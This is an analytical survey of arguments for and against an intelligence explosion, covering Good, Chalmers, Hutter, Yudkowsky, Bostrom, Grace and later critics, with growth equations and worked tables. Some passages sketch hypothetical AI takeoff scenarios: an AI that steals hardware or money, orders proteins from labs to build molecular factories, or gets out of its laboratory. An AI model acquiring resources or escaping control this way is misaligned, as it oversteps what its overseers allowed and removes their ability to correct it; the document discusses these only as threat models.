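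In a discussion at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience offered Chalmers a parody of the argument. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone taught to surpass every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, the teacher argued, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion.

The teaching argument is a fair test because it has the same steps as Good's paragraph. Nobody expects a teaching explosion, so at least one step must fail for teachers. Chalmers suggested that people may not be able to train a superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, especially near the limits of the human brain. A defender of Good's argument has to explain why machines would be different. One possible reason is that engineers can enlarge or redesign a computer, while a teacher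 has to work with pupils' existing brains. But that answer relies on facts about computers that are not in Good's paragraph.

Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis. He thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on it, and admitted that he had no knockdown argument that superintelligence was possible.

### Who would notice an explosion?

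One of the commentators, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, essentially agreed with Chalmers but thought he had avoided the question of what intelligence is. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagined a society of software minds in a virtual world whose computers keep getting faster. He asked what they would experience and what ordinary humans would see from outside.

If the extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the insiders might notice no change except that the outside world seems to slow down. If it goes into adding more minds, no individual becomes smarter. The society as a whole might, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter saw no clear link between the number of people who make a decision and how good it is. If the extra power speeds up only the minds, they have more time to think about each observation, and their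 decisions should improve. He thought there might be a limit to how much anyone can work out from limited information.

The outsiders would see the activity speed up. For a while they could record it and study it in slow motion, but eventually their equipment would be too slow. The insiders would also have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. Hutter doubted that people would still connect what they saw with intelligence. He asked whether there has been an intelligence explosion if neither group experiences one.

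Chalmers replied that a completely uniform speed-up is unlikely. Some processes would probably stay slow enough for comparison, and better algorithms would produce qualitative changes that insiders could notice. Hutter distinguished an inward explosion, which makes a fixed amount of matter compute more efficiently, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers. In an outward explosion, people would lose the competition for resources and have to flee, until the machines expanded too fast for anyone to escape. Hutter's question matters much less to these outsiders, because they would have an urgent problem whether or not they recognised it as intelligence.

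Hutter also considered whether intelligence has a maximum. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that no player can improve on, so in a world that contained only that game, faster computers could not produce an intelligence explosion. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but no computer could finish calculating it in practice. Hutter and Shane Legg had earlier proposed a general measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over all the environments it might face and gives simpler environments more weight. Scores range from 0 to 1, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer can run, has the highest.

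Hutter showed that whether a maximum level of intelligence rules out an explosion depends on the scale used to measure it. If a chess program's intelligence is $I = t$, it rises steadily from 0 to the maximum of 1 at time $t = 1$. On the scale $1/(1-I)$, the same program scores 2 at $t = 0.5$, 100 at $t = 0.99$, and infinity at $t = 1$. Hutter thought the original scale was more natural for chess, since a program with a score of 0.501 is only slightly better than one with 0.5. He left the question open for the real world. He doubted that humans are already close to the maximum, but could not rule it out.

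### Multiplying the steps

Writing a takeoff as separate steps invites an obvious objection. If the conclusion needs five things to happen and each has a probability of 0.8, the chance of all five is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

Someone can therefore find every step likely and still think the conclusion probably false.

Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon replied in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), the paper that Goertzel had found unoriginal, that several routes lead to the same outcome. If brain emulation fails, for example, machine learning might succeed. Suppose there are two independent routes, each with five steps at 0.8. Each fails with a probability of about 0.67, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

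$$1 - 0.67^2 \approx 0.55$$

Independence means that the failure of one route would not change the chance that the other succeeds. That is unlikely to be true of these routes. A war that destroyed the chip factories would stop both of them, and so would a limit on intelligence just above the human level. When the routes have steps in common, the second one helps less:

| Steps the two routes have in common | Chance that at least one succeeds |
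|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| Two | 0.49 |
| Four | 0.39 |
| All five | 0.33 |

Chalmers's argument offers several routes to AI and AI+, but they all depend on the amplification premise. A reader who gives that premise a probability of 0.5 can't give Chalmers's conclusion more than 0.5 based on this argument alone, however many ways there are to build AI+.

The multiplication can also make a conclusion look too unlikely. Each probability has to be the chance of a step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Someone in 2012 might have given 0.8 to the claim that a machine could improve its own software, but 0.95 if they already knew that the machine matched the best programmers. Five steps at 0.95 give 0.77. The number of steps also depends partly on how finely someone divides the story. Splitting each of the five steps in two and giving every half 0.8 reduces the result to 0.11, even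 though the story is the same. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* noticed this effect with brain emulation. Researchers had made progress by dividing the problem into many smaller tasks, but the long list of tasks made success seem further away.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Chalmers asked whether each machine could build a better one. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky considered how much better each new machine would be and how soon it would arrive. He was responding partly to a survey by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found many models of faster economic growth but "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur".

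Yudkowsky called the key quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. These let it do more thinking, which it can use in the same way. The return is how much extra thinking it gains for the thinking it put in.

He described three possibilities in terms of $k$. In a nuclear reactor, $k$ is the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the previous one, and it was 1.0006 in the first reactor, the Chicago pile. For an AI, $k$ stands loosely for how much further improvement each improvement leads to.

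| Value of $k$ | Yudkowsky's name for it | The argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Intelligence fizzle | Most problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain, and the easy discoveries run out |
| Slightly more than 1 | Intelligence combustion | The world economy has reinvested its discoveries for decades and has grown roughly exponentially |
| Much more than 1 | Intelligence explosion | People have never been able to reinvest in their own brains, and an AI could |

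In the fizzle, an AI that does $w$ units of work on itself gains only $\log(w)$. If it adds that gain to its work, the total return becomes $\log(w + \log(w))$. With natural logarithms and 1,000 units of work, the return is 6.908 the first time and 6.915 the second, after which it hardly changes. In Yudkowsky's scenario, engineers build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. It achieves much less than von Neumann did, because he and others have already made the easy discoveries. A million copies accomplish little more than one, so nobody finds them worth the cost.

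In the explosion, the first AI with large returns rewrites its software, or buys or steals access to far more hardware. It does not have to wait for a new chip factory, so the early part of the process avoids the six-month delay. By the time these quick gains run out, it is intelligent enough to design useful proteins and order them by e-mail from laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It uses the proteins to make molecular factories, which make faster processors.

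Yudkowsky drew some of his evidence for high returns from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the difficulty of making better brains did not seem to rise exponentially. He called this comparison "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote. It is relevant to the fizzle, which assumes that each gain takes exponentially more work. But evolution did not become a better designer as brains improved, so the comparison is evidence about how hard the steps are, not about how much faster a smarter designer would complete them.

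He also pointed out a limit to the comparison with a nuclear pile. An AI might look for a way around anything that slowed its growth, much as a company looks for another supplier, whereas uranium does not try to push out a control rod. He therefore thought the problem belonged more to economics than to physics.

Yudkowsky hoped people could at least find out whether AI's growth would be explosive. He did not expect anyone to match the precision of Enrico Fermi, who could calculate which layer of uranium would make his pile self-sustaining, because people understood minds much less well than Fermi understood neutrons. He proposed that everyone in the debate write their view as a curve of returns and state which other curves they thought history had ruled out. Since 1998, Hanson and Yudkowsky had each cited history without a way to settle which cases were relevant. With the curves written down,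 other people could at least check whether the record excluded the ones each person rejected.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* includes a rule for growth. In the form given in *Superintelligence 6*, Grace's guide to the chapter, it is

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to raise the system's intelligence.

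Bostrom thought recalcitrance was high for organisations, because people constantly work to improve them and the world still becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year. It might be low for hardware, because a project can buy more of it. He found it hard to judge for AI algorithms, but it could be very low if researchers lacked only one last insight.

The consequences of the rule depend on how recalcitrance changes. Let $I$ be a machine's intelligence and $R$ its recalcitrance. If the machine does all the work of improving itself, the simplest assumption is that optimisation power equals $I$, which gives

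$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{I}{R}$$

Start with $I = 1$, and let $c$ be a constant:

- **If $R = c$**, recalcitrance stays the same. Then $dI/dt = I/c$, so $I = e^{t/c}$ and growth is exponential.
- **If $R = cI$**, each gain in intelligence makes the next one proportionately harder. Then $dI/dt = 1/c$, so $I = 1 + t/c$ and growth is linear.
- **If $R = c/I$**, each gain makes the next one easier. Then $dI/dt = I^2/c$, so $I = 1/(1 - t/c)$, which becomes infinite at $t = c$.

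With $c = 10$ and time in years, all three machines start by growing at 10% a year:

| Years | Recalcitrance constant | Recalcitrance rises with $I$ | Recalcitrance falls as $I$ rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.105 | 1.100 | 1.111 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 1.90 | 10.0 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 1.99 | 100 |
| 20 | 7.39 | 3.00 | Infinite since year 10 |
| 50 | 148 | 6.00 | Infinite since year 10 |

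After a year the three machines differ by only about 1%, so even someone who could measure their progress that precisely would have trouble telling which was about to take off.

Outsiders supply much of the optimisation power until a machine can do most of the work on itself. Bostrom defined the **crossover** as the point after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from people's work on it. He expected investors and researchers to put a lot of effort into AI once it reached human level, and the AI's own growing ability to supply most of the optimisation power after the crossover. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

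Grace used Google to show how far an ordinary project is from crossover. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their working time, so they will make the next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast as they would have without it. To reach crossover, Google would have to supply most of what its employees need to work, perhaps by organising their thoughts and driving their cars.

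Nothing sudden has to happen at crossover. If outsiders supply a constant effort $W$ and recalcitrance stays at $c$, then $dI/dt = (W + I)/c$. At crossover $I = W$, so the machine is improving twice as fast as outsiders alone could improve it. If outsiders alone would need a century to double its intelligence from there, the outsiders and the machine together would at first be on course to do it in fifty years. An explosion can follow soon afterwards only if the outsiders were already making very rapid progress or recalcitrance falls.

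### Grace's reconstruction

Grace thought the case for a fairly fast takeoff was one of the most controversial arguments in Bostrom's book. She wrote it out in ten lines, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. Growth in intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, by definition.
2. Recalcitrance will probably fall or stay steady when AI reaches human level.
3. Optimisation power will increase after AI reaches human level.
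4. The ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance will stay similarly high for a while before crossover.
5. A high ratio before crossover will produce explosive growth, or else crossover is close.
6. So human-level AI will reach crossover within minutes to years.
7. After crossover, optimisation power will climb ever faster as the AI's ability grows.
8. Recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence.
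9. So AI at crossover will reach superintelligence within minutes to years.
10. So human-level AI will probably become superintelligent within minutes to years.

She gave page references to the book for lines 2, 3 and 7. Lines 4, 5 and 8 have none and do not follow from other lines. She noted that the argument seemed to use some assumptions the chapter did not make explicit. She did not think the argument held, and asked readers whether she had failed to do it justice.

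Grace considered line 5 the most controversial. People often put more effort into a project without the project growing large enough to supply most of its own needs. A commenter under her post wanted Bostrom to estimate how much optimisation power would grow and where crossover would be. The commenter argued that without such numbers, the case did not distinguish AI from other technologies that attract a lot of money.

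Line 9 has a similar gap. If recalcitrance stays constant after crossover, growth is exponential, and a hundredfold increase takes $4.6c$, which is about a month if $c$ is a week and 46 years if $c$ is ten years. Lines 7 and 8 are true in both cases, so the range of minutes to years must depend on a value of $c$ that neither line gives.

Another comment challenged line 2. Bostrom had suggested that a human-level AI might improve quickly by reading the whole internet or by running on much more hardware. The commenter asked why its makers would not have used these methods already. An AI that could read very fast would have read most of the internet before it reached human level, and a project would have bought extra hardware as soon as it was cheap and useful. These easy gains would already be used up, so recalcitrance at human level would be higher than Bostrom expected.

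Readers offered several answers. One suggested that an AI below human level might be unable to read at all and then suddenly become able to, but admitted that the sudden change would itself need explaining. Another answer was that a human-level AI could earn or steal money for hardware its makers could not afford. This might matter to a small team with little money, but much less to a well-funded government project.

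The best answer accepts the objection. If an AI already has enormous speed and knowledge when its reasoning matches a human's, it is then better than a human overall. It does not need a burst of growth after reaching human level, because it has already made the easy gains. Later language models fit this description, since companies trained them on much of the internet long before anyone thought their reasoning matched a person's. But this kind of takeoff begins earlier and looks more gradual than one in which a machine reaches human level before making any of the easy gains.

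### What the equations measure

Some readers complained that schematic equations like these only look precise, because intelligence has no agreed unit and so nobody can say what a rate of 0.1 means. One of Grace's commenters asked whether a computer that can calculate twice as many square roots as another is twice as intelligent, or whether people should instead count how many days further ahead it can predict the weather.

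The shape of the curve can depend on the choice of scale. The machine whose recalcitrance falls has intelligence $I = 1/(1 - t/10)$. If its intelligence is instead measured as $J = 1 - 1/I$, then $J = t/10$, and the runaway machine improves at a steady rate and reaches a maximum of 1 after ten years, just like Hutter's chess program. Chalmers had noticed this difficulty, and wrote that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore limited the argument to scales that fit people's ordinary sense of how much smarter one mind is than another. This restriction is reasonable but too vague to distinguish exponential growth from linear growth.

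Arguments about how fast something is growing are clearer when they first specify what is growing. Solomonoff's 1985 equations were about money, computing power and numbers of researchers, all countable quantities. A later critique, David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, begins by specifying the quantity that is supposed to accelerate. Grace's readers discussed using economic productivity in place of intelligence, but one objected that a superintelligence might change the economy so much that prices would become meaningless.

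Another problem with Bostrom's rule is that it is true by definition. Recalcitrance is whatever number makes the two sides equal, so no observation can contradict the rule unless someone measures recalcitrance separately. The rule still shows where people disagree, though it gives them no reason to change their minds. Those who expect a fizzle think recalcitrance will rise faster than ability, and those who expect an explosion think it won't.

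Grace ran a small test of the claim that more interest and money would speed up AI. She chose renewable energy before she knew what the figures would show, because she expected its funding to have been unstable. Government funding had risen steeply around 1980, after the oil crisis, but she found surprisingly little relationship between funding and several measures of technical progress, some of which followed almost straight lines. This is weak evidence, since it covers only one technology and research money may take many years to have an effect. But if the extra money did buy extra effort, recalcitrance must by definition have risen along with it, so Bostrom's equation fits this history as well as it would have fitted a sudden boom.

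## What outside critics took the theory to say, 2012 to 2025

Most outsiders met the theory as a brief narrative rather than a growth equation. In January 2013 the philosopher Huw Price wrote in the New York Times about the dangers of a singularity. Eyal Dechter's response, *Is AI scary?* (2013), summarized the theory in one sentence, hedged with "I guess": people build machines smarter than themselves, those machines build smarter ones, and AI explodes exponentially. That summary is close to Good's paragraph, though Good's doesn't mention exponential growth. Dechter was "not remotely worried", based on many months of work on an AI algorithm, but chose not to explain why. Other critics did give reasons, and each started from a picture of what proponents believed.

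### A long weekend

The AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers, who was half inclined to believe the theory, imagined in *What about the Singularity?* (2006) that his laboratory built a human-level AI "one Friday around noon". Everyone goes to celebrate without shutting down the computers and returns 72 hours later. If the AI thinks a million times as fast as a person, it has had more than 8,200 years to decide what to do next. Kuipers joked that he didn't worry much because it would probably have gone insane from boredom. But if it had found ways to educate itself and made others like it for company, he could not imagine any limit to what it might do.

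The machine in this story never has to redesign itself, so the story is more about speed than about Good's explosion. It also depends on the factor of a million, which Kuipers took from the speed of electronics. He noted that the brain does far more things at once than any computer. If it does a million times as many, a computer with parts a million times as fast only matches the brain, and the weekend lasts 72 hours for the AI too. Kuipers thought the whole internet came closer to the brain in how much it does at once, but the AI would have to get out of the laboratory to use it.

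In 2016, the AI researcher Toby Walsh disputed the inference from faster thinking to greater intelligence. He argued that a dog will never beat a decent human chess player, however fast it thinks. Vinge had used almost the same example in 1993 to distinguish a faster mind from a better one, so proponents already knew the objection. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists Walsh's arguments alongside replies. One reply is that engineers might copy a human brain, and a sped-up human starts with abilities that a dog lacks.

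Walsh also asked why human level should be a critical threshold. Everitt and his colleagues answer by citing the physicist Max Tegmark's three stages of life. Bacteria evolve their bodies and their behaviour, humans can redesign what they know but not their brains, and an AGI could redesign both. This explains why a machine might improve faster than a person, but not why the faster improvement would start at human level.

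Walsh also argued that intelligence may have a limit, that returns may diminish, and that growth can look fast on one scale and ordinary on another. Everitt and colleagues answer the point about limits with Bostrom's suggestion that an AGI might think a million times as fast as a human and do over a millennium of mental work in a day. Such a machine could be hard to control even if it were no wiser than a person. They call Walsh's arguments "far from conclusive", but showing that an intelligence explosion is possible does not refute Walsh, who claimed only that one is far from inevitable.

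### Can one mind be general?

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, published a 2017 essay that circulated under two titles, one calling an intelligence explosion impossible and the other implausible. The Lifeboat Foundation's copy, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, opens with Good's original paragraph, including the condition about docility that MIRI's FAQ leaves out.

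As Chollet described the theory, a seed AI slightly more capable than humans designs better AIs and soon surpasses people by orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this was "more or less" what he had meant by "seed AI". That was generous to Chollet, because the seed AI in Yudkowsky's 1999 plan was "initially dumber than human". Yudkowsky rejected another part of the description, in which intelligence is a "brain in jar" that can grow regardless of its surroundings, saying he knew of no major technical writer who had claimed that.

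Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist, because a theorem shows that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered with coin flips. Laplace's rule of succession predicts the next flip from the earlier ones. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives the chance of heads as

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Suppose a coin lands heads 73% of the time. After 100 flips with 73 heads, Laplace's rule gives 74/102, or about 0.725. A rigid rule that always answers 0.73 does slightly better. But if the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, Laplace's rule gives about 0.08, while the rigid rule still answers 0.73. If every sequence of flips is equally likely, neither rule beats answering 0.5, as the theorem implies. But the real world has patterns, so some methods work on many more problems than others. The theorem therefore fails as an objection, though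 this doesn't establish how general a machine can become.

Chollet also argued that people with very high IQs do not take over the world, and that it takes a whole civilisation to build an AI. He expected that no single AI would build one better than itself, just as no single human can build a mind better than their own. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains are nearly alike, so differences between people reveal little about a mind with a hundred times the hardware. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything human players had learned.

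The example shows that one system can outdo a civilisation at something, but Go has exact rules, and a program can play as many games as it has time for without leaving the computer. AI research also needs experiments, which Yudkowsky allowed for. He guessed that making AI researchers think 1,000 times as fast might speed up progress only 50-fold, and that making their processors 1,000 times as fast would speed it up at most 5-fold. On his estimate, bottlenecks would waste 95% of the researchers' extra speed, but they would still make fifty years' worth of progress in one year.

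Chollet's last argument was that science already improves itself, yet advances at a steady pace because new obstacles keep arising. He also denied that any complex real system grows exponentially. Yudkowsky replied that the world economy does. He broadly agreed that recent science had not sped up, but blamed human bureaucracies and did not expect a single AI to have the same problem. World economic growth refutes Chollet's general claim, but at a few per cent a year it is far slower than an intelligence explosion would be.

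### Ladders and experiments

Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding editor of *Wired*, described the theory as a myth resting on five assumptions: that AI is already getting smarter exponentially, that it will become general like human intelligence, that silicon can hold a human mind, that intelligence can grow without limit, and that a superintelligence could solve most problems. The Long Now Foundation's *The AI Cargo Cult* describes his essay as widely shared.

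He objected most strongly to the idea of a ladder of intelligence on which machines climb past people. Squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. He concluded that "smarter than humans" has no meaning.

The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He pointed out that a baseball centre fielder needs several separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten because each beats him at all of them. A machine could be smarter than humans in the same sense. Felten added that superintelligence could exist even if all five assumptions were false, since it only has to outperform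 people.

Kelly also asked how anyone knows that humans are not already at the maximum. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Alexey Turchin (2018) points out that humanity as a whole solves problems no individual can, which is a reason to doubt that humans are at the maximum. Another reply to Kelly, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, argues that the trade-offs that limit evolved minds need not limit machines.

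Kelly's best argument is against what he called "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Cells take days or years to respond to an experiment, however clever the experimenter is. Physicists a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He applied this to AI too, because inventing new kinds of minds also takes trial and error.

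Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, has since put numbers on this kind of limit. (Luuk quotes Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky word for word, to avoid attacking a paraphrase.) In Luuk's model, a researcher picks the best available idea to test with probability $\beta$, and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction $r$ of the ideas are productive. The chance of picking a productive idea is

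$$\beta + (1-\beta)r$$

If 1% of the ideas are productive, a researcher with $\beta = 0.9$ succeeds 90.1% of the time and one with $\beta = 0.1$ succeeds 10.9% of the time. The better researcher therefore makes progress about eight times as fast, and this ratio can never exceed nine. Slow tests matter more than skill at choosing ideas. In a simulated physical field where each test took 100 times as long, even a researcher who always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in a digital field.

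In the model, intelligence affects only which test a researcher chooses, but a better researcher might also invent a quicker test or learn more from each one. Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital work, which includes much of AI research.

### Thirty years of chess ratings

Kelly asked Kurzweil, the best-known believer in exponential progress, for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI improves by levels, and that each new level takes exponentially more computing and complexity, so exponentially growing effort adds levels at a steady rate. Kelly thought this was almost the opposite of an explosion.

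Felten made a similar argument with data in a series of four posts in January 2018. The first, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, rejected the idea that machine intelligence could grow to infinity, which Solomonoff had also rejected in 1985. The second, on the Princeton CITP blog, discussed chess. Computing power had doubled about every 18 months, and chess algorithms had improved at a similar exponential rate, yet the ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years.

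These were Elo ratings, on which a player 100 points above another should win 64% of the time. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. If intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after a time $T$ it has grown roughly as $T \log T$. Increasing the time tenfold, from $T = 100$ to $T = 1{,}000$, multiplies intelligence by 15, compared with 10 for linear growth. Felten found such diminishing returns "very plausible" for machine design but said nobody could know for sure. He was disputing Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

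According to Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), some readers objected that a steady rise in Elo rating is really an exponential rise in quality. The formula behind the ratings shows what they meant. If one player is $d$ points above another, the odds of winning are $10^{d/400}$ to 1. Suppose that a program gains 50 points a year and plays against its original version, with no draws:

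| Years | Rating gain | Odds of beating the original | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 500 | 18 to 1 | 94.7% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 316 to 1 | 99.7% |
| 30 | 1,500 | 5,623 to 1 | 99.98% |

The rating rises in a straight line, the odds of winning double every 2.4 years, and the share of games won levels off. All three columns describe the same games, so whether progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the scale.

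For self-improvement, the relevant measure is how much sooner a better AI would finish the next improvement. None of these scales measures that, because a chess program doesn't design the next chess program. Researchers could measure the time saved in months, for example by timing each halving of the cost of training a given model. Changing the scale of intelligence would not change those times. Felten's chess record therefore makes weak returns believable but doesn't show that AI research has them.

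In his fourth post, on Freedom to Tinker (2018), Felten described a model in which better performance at a task adds much value only within a certain range. He acknowledged that a better solution to one task might also help with others, multiplying the gain. For a self-improving AI, the most important of these other tasks would be AI research.

### Growth as an extraordinary claim

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the most detailed critique in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He describes the theory as having three parts: the general intelligence of self-improving machines grows at an accelerating rate, the growth lasts until the machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and human history changes fundamentally as a result. He names Good, Solomonoff, Chalmers and Bostrom among the theory's defenders.

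The description fits Bostrom best. According to Thorstad, machine intelligence in one of Bostrom's models grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The description fits Chalmers less well, because he allowed decades for each of the later steps. Thorstad suggests that doubling every two years is too slow for an explosion, since a thousandfold gain would take twenty years, but that rate would be fast enough for Chalmers's argument. The description also fits Solomonoff less well, because the artificial researchers in his equations become more numerous but not more intelligent.

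Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four reasons to expect growth to slow:

- **Good ideas become harder to find.** A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- **One slow part can hold up the rest.** If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast.
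- **Resources and physical laws set limits.** The smallest transistors are only about ten times the width of an atom.
- **Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** Exponential increases in computing have brought roughly linear gains in Go, protein folding and weather prediction, as well as chess.

The best reply is that research may get harder more slowly than the supply of artificial researchers could grow. Thorstad reports that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, while chips kept doubling in capacity every two years. That makes about 21 doublings, each needing roughly 14% more research effort than the last. If artificial researchers did the work, and each doubling of computing power let their owners run twice as many, the available effort would double each time while the effort needed rose by only 14%, so the doublings would come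 faster and faster. Thorstad himself notes that many models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns.

This reply holds only if factories and experiments keep up, so his point about slow parts is the more serious one. But a process sped up tenfold still makes a decade of progress in a year. Such a limit rules out infinite growth and an overnight takeoff, but not a takeoff lasting a few years.

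Thorstad also found a weakness in Bostrom's case for falling recalcitrance, the difficulty of each further gain. Bostrom had supposed that a system's capacity might double every 18 months under constant effort, roughly in line with Moore's law. Thorstad objected that the effort behind Moore's law had not been constant. He also pointed out that although transistor counts rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

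Thorstad concluded that recalcitrance had risen, but this again depends on the scale used for intelligence. Chip capacity grew about three-millionfold from 1971 to 2014, while the effort behind each doubling grew 18-fold, so the effort per added transistor fell enormously. Recalcitrance therefore fell if intelligence rises in proportion to the number of transistors, but rose 18-fold if each doubling adds the same amount of intelligence. Thorstad invited defenders to produce a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and researchers have since proposed one, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

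### Sixty years without an explosion

Mohamed El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025) objects more simply that, sixty years after Good's paper, there have been "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion. El Louadi writes that experiments in self-improvement made small gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off, and that humans devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025. He attributes the phrase "far beyond the human level in all respects" to Good, but it isn't in Good's famous paragraph.

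Good predicted that an intelligence explosion would follow once someone built an ultraintelligent machine, and nobody had built one by 2025. The lack of an explosion therefore does not test his prediction, though it is evidence against the view that weaker machines would start one by themselves.

El Louadi's data on research costs are more relevant. Annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores cannot exceed 100%, and a system that improves from 88% to 91.6% gains only 3.6 points while making 30% fewer errors. Costs did rise, but the shrinking gains may mainly reflect the test's ceiling. His claim that humans supply all the new ideas also looks outdated, since AI companies reported in 2026 that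 their models were doing a growing share of the research.

### Who held the claims under attack

These critics repeatedly take the theory to claim that intelligence is a single quantity, that human level is a special threshold, and that the machine improves alone.

Bostrom came close to asserting that intelligence is one quantity when he wrote an equation for its growth, and Kelly took the ladder of intelligence from a graph in Bostrom's book. Good did not need to claim that intelligence is one quantity, because his ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, the same kind of comparison as Felten's centre fielder. Chalmers had restated his argument for readers who rejected a single scale of intelligence.

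Turchin drops the claim altogether but still warns about self-improving AI. He describes an AI's intelligence as its chances of solving each possible problem. One AI might solve ten out of ten moderately hard problems and another nine out of ten harder ones. The first would be the better driver and the second the better scientist, even though their averages are about the same.

Turchin argues that an AI can improve its hardware, learning, code and system of goals, which he divides into about 30 sublevels. Returns diminish on each sublevel, but the gains may multiply. If every sublevel improved by just 10%, the combined gain would be about 17-fold, compared with fourfold if the gains were added. He concludes that an AI could become mildly superintelligent even if none of the improvements made the next one easier.

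He also expects testing to slow the process down. To confirm that a new chess program is 1% better than the old one, a programmer needs more than 10,000 games, which take a home computer about a day. Even that may be too few, because if the two programs were equally good, the new one would still win by 5,050 games to 4,950 or more about one time in six.

The argument for an explosion therefore requires one self-reinforcing ability, designing better AI, rather than a single quantity called intelligence.

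The claim about human level has a more mixed history. Goertzel held a version of it, but Yudkowsky's 2001 guess put the start of a takeoff below human level, and Turchin thinks dangerous self-improvement could start in a system that is good at writing code but poor at most other things. Yudkowsky also expected AI to pass people quickly for a separate reason, that the range of human ability is narrow. A 2017 Slate Star Codex post discusses why the gap between a mouse and an average person seems so much larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. A machine improving at a constant rate would cross a narrow range quickly, even if no threshold within it sped up the machine's progress.

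Walsh's question about why human level should matter still has a good answer. Humans currently do the research, so machines that match them at it can add substantially to the work. But the relevant level is the research community's ability, as Solomonoff and Hall both saw, and a machine could reach it without being humanlike in other ways.

Proponents did sometimes claim that the machine improves itself without human help. LessWrong's wiki entry on seed AI made this claim without qualification, and Yudkowsky made it about the final stage of improvement in his 2001 definition of a hard takeoff. But Solomonoff described machines joining a community of human researchers, and Goertzel expected machines and people to cooperate for years.

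In *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg develop the point about tools that Chollet also made. They separate individual intelligence from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes using technology. This distinction is a problem for a theory about an isolated mind, but an AI connected to the internet can use most of civilisation's digital tools. An intelligence explosion also doesn't have to be local, since it could involve thousands of machines, their owners and the factories that supply them.

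### Philosophies of technological change

Mark Fisher and John Severini, who study government at Georgetown University, argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are better understood as philosophical disagreements about technological change than as disagreements about the technology. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who think radical change is either inevitable (the strong version) or only likely (the weak version), and "skeptics". The two camps disagree about whether intelligence requires biology, how far ahead anyone can predict, and what shape technological progress takes.

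The critics' best evidence is that the arguments look similar even when they concern different technologies. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production to a general law of acceleration, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil did much the same with computer chips. He accepted that each technology eventually levels off, but held that a new one always takes over and keeps the overall curve exponential. Facts about a particular chip can't settle whether that pattern will continue.

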